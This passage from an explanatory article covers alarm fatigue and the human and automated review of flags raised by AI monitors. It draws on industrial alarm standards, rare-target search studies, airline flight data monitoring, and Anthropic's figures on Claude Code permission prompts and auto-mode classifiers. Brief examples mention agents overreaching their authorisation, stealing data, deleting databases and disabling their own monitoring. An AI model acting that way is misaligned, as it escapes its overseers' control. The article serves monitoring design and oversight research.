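- More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a *flood*, which is more than an operator can manage. Floods should take up less than 1% of the time.
- About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

The first limit is based on the time an operator needs to understand a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), meeting the EEMUA recommendations can require cutting the number of alarms to a tenth of what it was.

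The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust the figures, and an AI operator would need to do so. Investigating a change in a failure rate might take an engineer half a day, so a team of five could handle ten alarms a day at most. This limit on staff time can determine the statistical threshold. If the team accepts one false alarm a day from 10,000 streams, each stream needs an average run length of 10,000 days between false alarms.

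### Rare targets are easy to miss

A reviewer who opens 112 flags to find one true failure may overlook it. In the 2000s, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target and varied only how often it was there. The volunteers missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that across many such experiments the miss rate rose from 10% to 30–40% or more. At a miss rate of 30–40%, reviewers in the running example would confirm only 11 to 13 of the 18 true failures in a random sample of flags.

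Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have also found it in radiologists and airport screeners. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that three or four in 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have the disease, so true cases are even rarer there than among the flags in the running example.

Most studies suggest that when targets are rare, people can still tell them from other objects but need stronger evidence before reporting one. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. They compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time.

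Feedback also matters. People who learn after each case whether they were right see that "no" is nearly always correct, and become more reluctant to say "yes". Without feedback, the effect disappeared in some experiments. In others that asked people to sort borderline cases into categories, it reversed, and people widened their definition of a category as clear examples became scarce. Caruso and colleagues describe both results. Reviewers of AI flags could therefore overlook real failures or start confirming harmless answers as failures.

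Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped. Occasional short periods in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right improved performance, but also increased false alarms. Larger rewards for finding rare targets can improve detection, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than the reward.

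An AI operator can copy the bursts by occasionally giving reviewers a short batch with many known failures and showing them the answers afterwards. The operator can also hide known failures in the ordinary queue to measure how many the reviewers miss. The operator has to leave all planted cases out of the counts and check whether reviewers start confirming harmless messages as failures more often.

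### Recent studies of people checking AI

The largest recent test concerns permission prompts, in which a coding agent asks its user to approve a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught six that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

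People are probably more careful with their own work than these numbers suggest. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no files of their own to lose, and Anthropic was comparing them with a product it sells. In real use, people approve 97% of such prompts, but most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people look more closely at a few important decisions than at a constant stream of small ones.

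A stricter threshold can also leave people with harder cases. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested 801 untrained people on pairs of faces. Most pairs showed different people whom commercial software would mistake for the same person. The reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs that would fool the software only at a loose threshold, but 21% of those that would still fool it at a strict one. They did not see the software's verdict. In practice, seeing it might make reviewers more inclined to agree with it.

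Despite this, the stricter threshold is still beneficial in the running example. Suppose reviewers recognise every true failure but wrongly confirm 10% of the false flags at the original threshold and 20% at the stricter one. At the original threshold, 2,000 reviews produce 18 correct confirmations and about 198 wrong ones. At the stricter threshold, they produce 1,500 correct confirmations and 100 wrong ones.

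### Different responses for different severity

Airlines have long sorted events by severity. In *flight data monitoring*, software searches the recorded data from every flight for *exceedances*, such as landing too hard or descending too fast. EOFDM's *Flight data monitoring, analysis techniques and principles* (2021), a European guide for airlines, gives an example with four severity levels. The table's last column adds possible AI counterparts.

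| Level | Example in flight | Airline's response | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Descending slightly too fast for a moment | Watch the trend | Ignoring a requested format |
| 1 | "Sink rate" warning | Watch the trend and plan a remedy | Inventing a search result |
| 2 | "Pull up" warning | Find the root cause of each event | Naming a dangerous dose |
| 3 | Near collision with the ground | Fully investigate each event | An agent disabling its own monitoring |

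The cost rule explains the difference. At level 3, a miss does so much harm that even a small chance of a real problem justifies an investigation. One confirmed event is therefore enough, even though it does not show that the failure rate has risen. At level 0, one event does little harm and provides almost no evidence, so only a rate or a trend can justify investigating.

One *flag* is not enough, however, even at level 3. With a billion messages a day, a detector with a specificity of 99.9999% raises about 1,000 false flags a day, which would take up half of the reviewers' capacity. EOFDM recommends validating every severe event of a kind that should be rare before it enters the statistics. It also recommends trying a new rule on a week's or a month's flights to estimate how many false events it will produce, because people have to check them. An AI operator can test a new rule on old logs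 in the same way.

The scheme does not work when a serious failure is common. EOFDM expects level 2 events to be rare, but if the failure in the running example is a dangerous dose, it happens 10,000 times a day. Nobody can find the root cause of every case, so the operator has to investigate a sample and treat the baseline rate as the problem. A control chart would not flag a high baseline, because it raises an alarm only when the rate changes.

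One measurement can also have several thresholds. If an airline requires its aircraft to be ready for landing by 1,000 feet, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CAP 739* (2013) suggests triggers at 1,000, 800 and 600 feet, with the first marking normal variation and the last an exceptional event. An AI operator could similarly grade an agent's unrequested deletions by whether they affect a temporary file, a project or a company's main database.

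Severity computed from recorded data is not the same as risk, so EOFDM leaves the assessment of risk to an analyst who knows the circumstances. For example, an agent that deletes a database has caused little harm if the database was a test copy, while an event with a lower computed severity may have come close to disaster.

Airlines also keep measurements from flights that don't cross any trigger level. CAA's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* explains that these can reveal a trend before any flight crosses one. A detector's scores on unflagged messages could be used the same way, since they may show a gradual rise before more messages cross the threshold.

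### Does automated triage remove the burden?

If people are slow, tired and easily bored, a language model could read the flags instead. The permission-prompt experiment supports this, and automation also makes some false alarms much less disruptive. When Claude Code's classifier blocks a harmless command, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so the false alarm often causes only a single retry. By the cost rule, less disruptive false alarms justify a lower threshold. The classifier escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

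But the classifier also makes errors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for an earlier, two-stage version. A fast filter reads each command that needs checking, and a slower stage re-examines whatever the filter flags.

| | Harmless commands blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
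| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removed about 95% of the false positives but more than doubled the share of real cases missed, to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%. Later tests gave a miss rate of 11% for the planted commands and 7% for artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. These figures come from different tests and versions, and Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

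Instructions can also make an AI reviewer careless. In *Counting the Bandages*, a model reviewed 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft on average. Nine lookups would have covered every line of a draft. An operator who tells a triage model that nearly all flags are false may get a similar result, even if the statement is true.

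The operator therefore has to keep checking what the triage model dismisses. Suppose the model screens the million messages flagged each day in the running example, catches 90% of the real failures and dismisses about 990,000 messages, including 900 real failures. People who review 200 dismissed messages a day will find about five failures a month. If an update reduces the model's sensitivity to 50%, they will find about 27 a month. The check takes a tenth of the reviewers' time.
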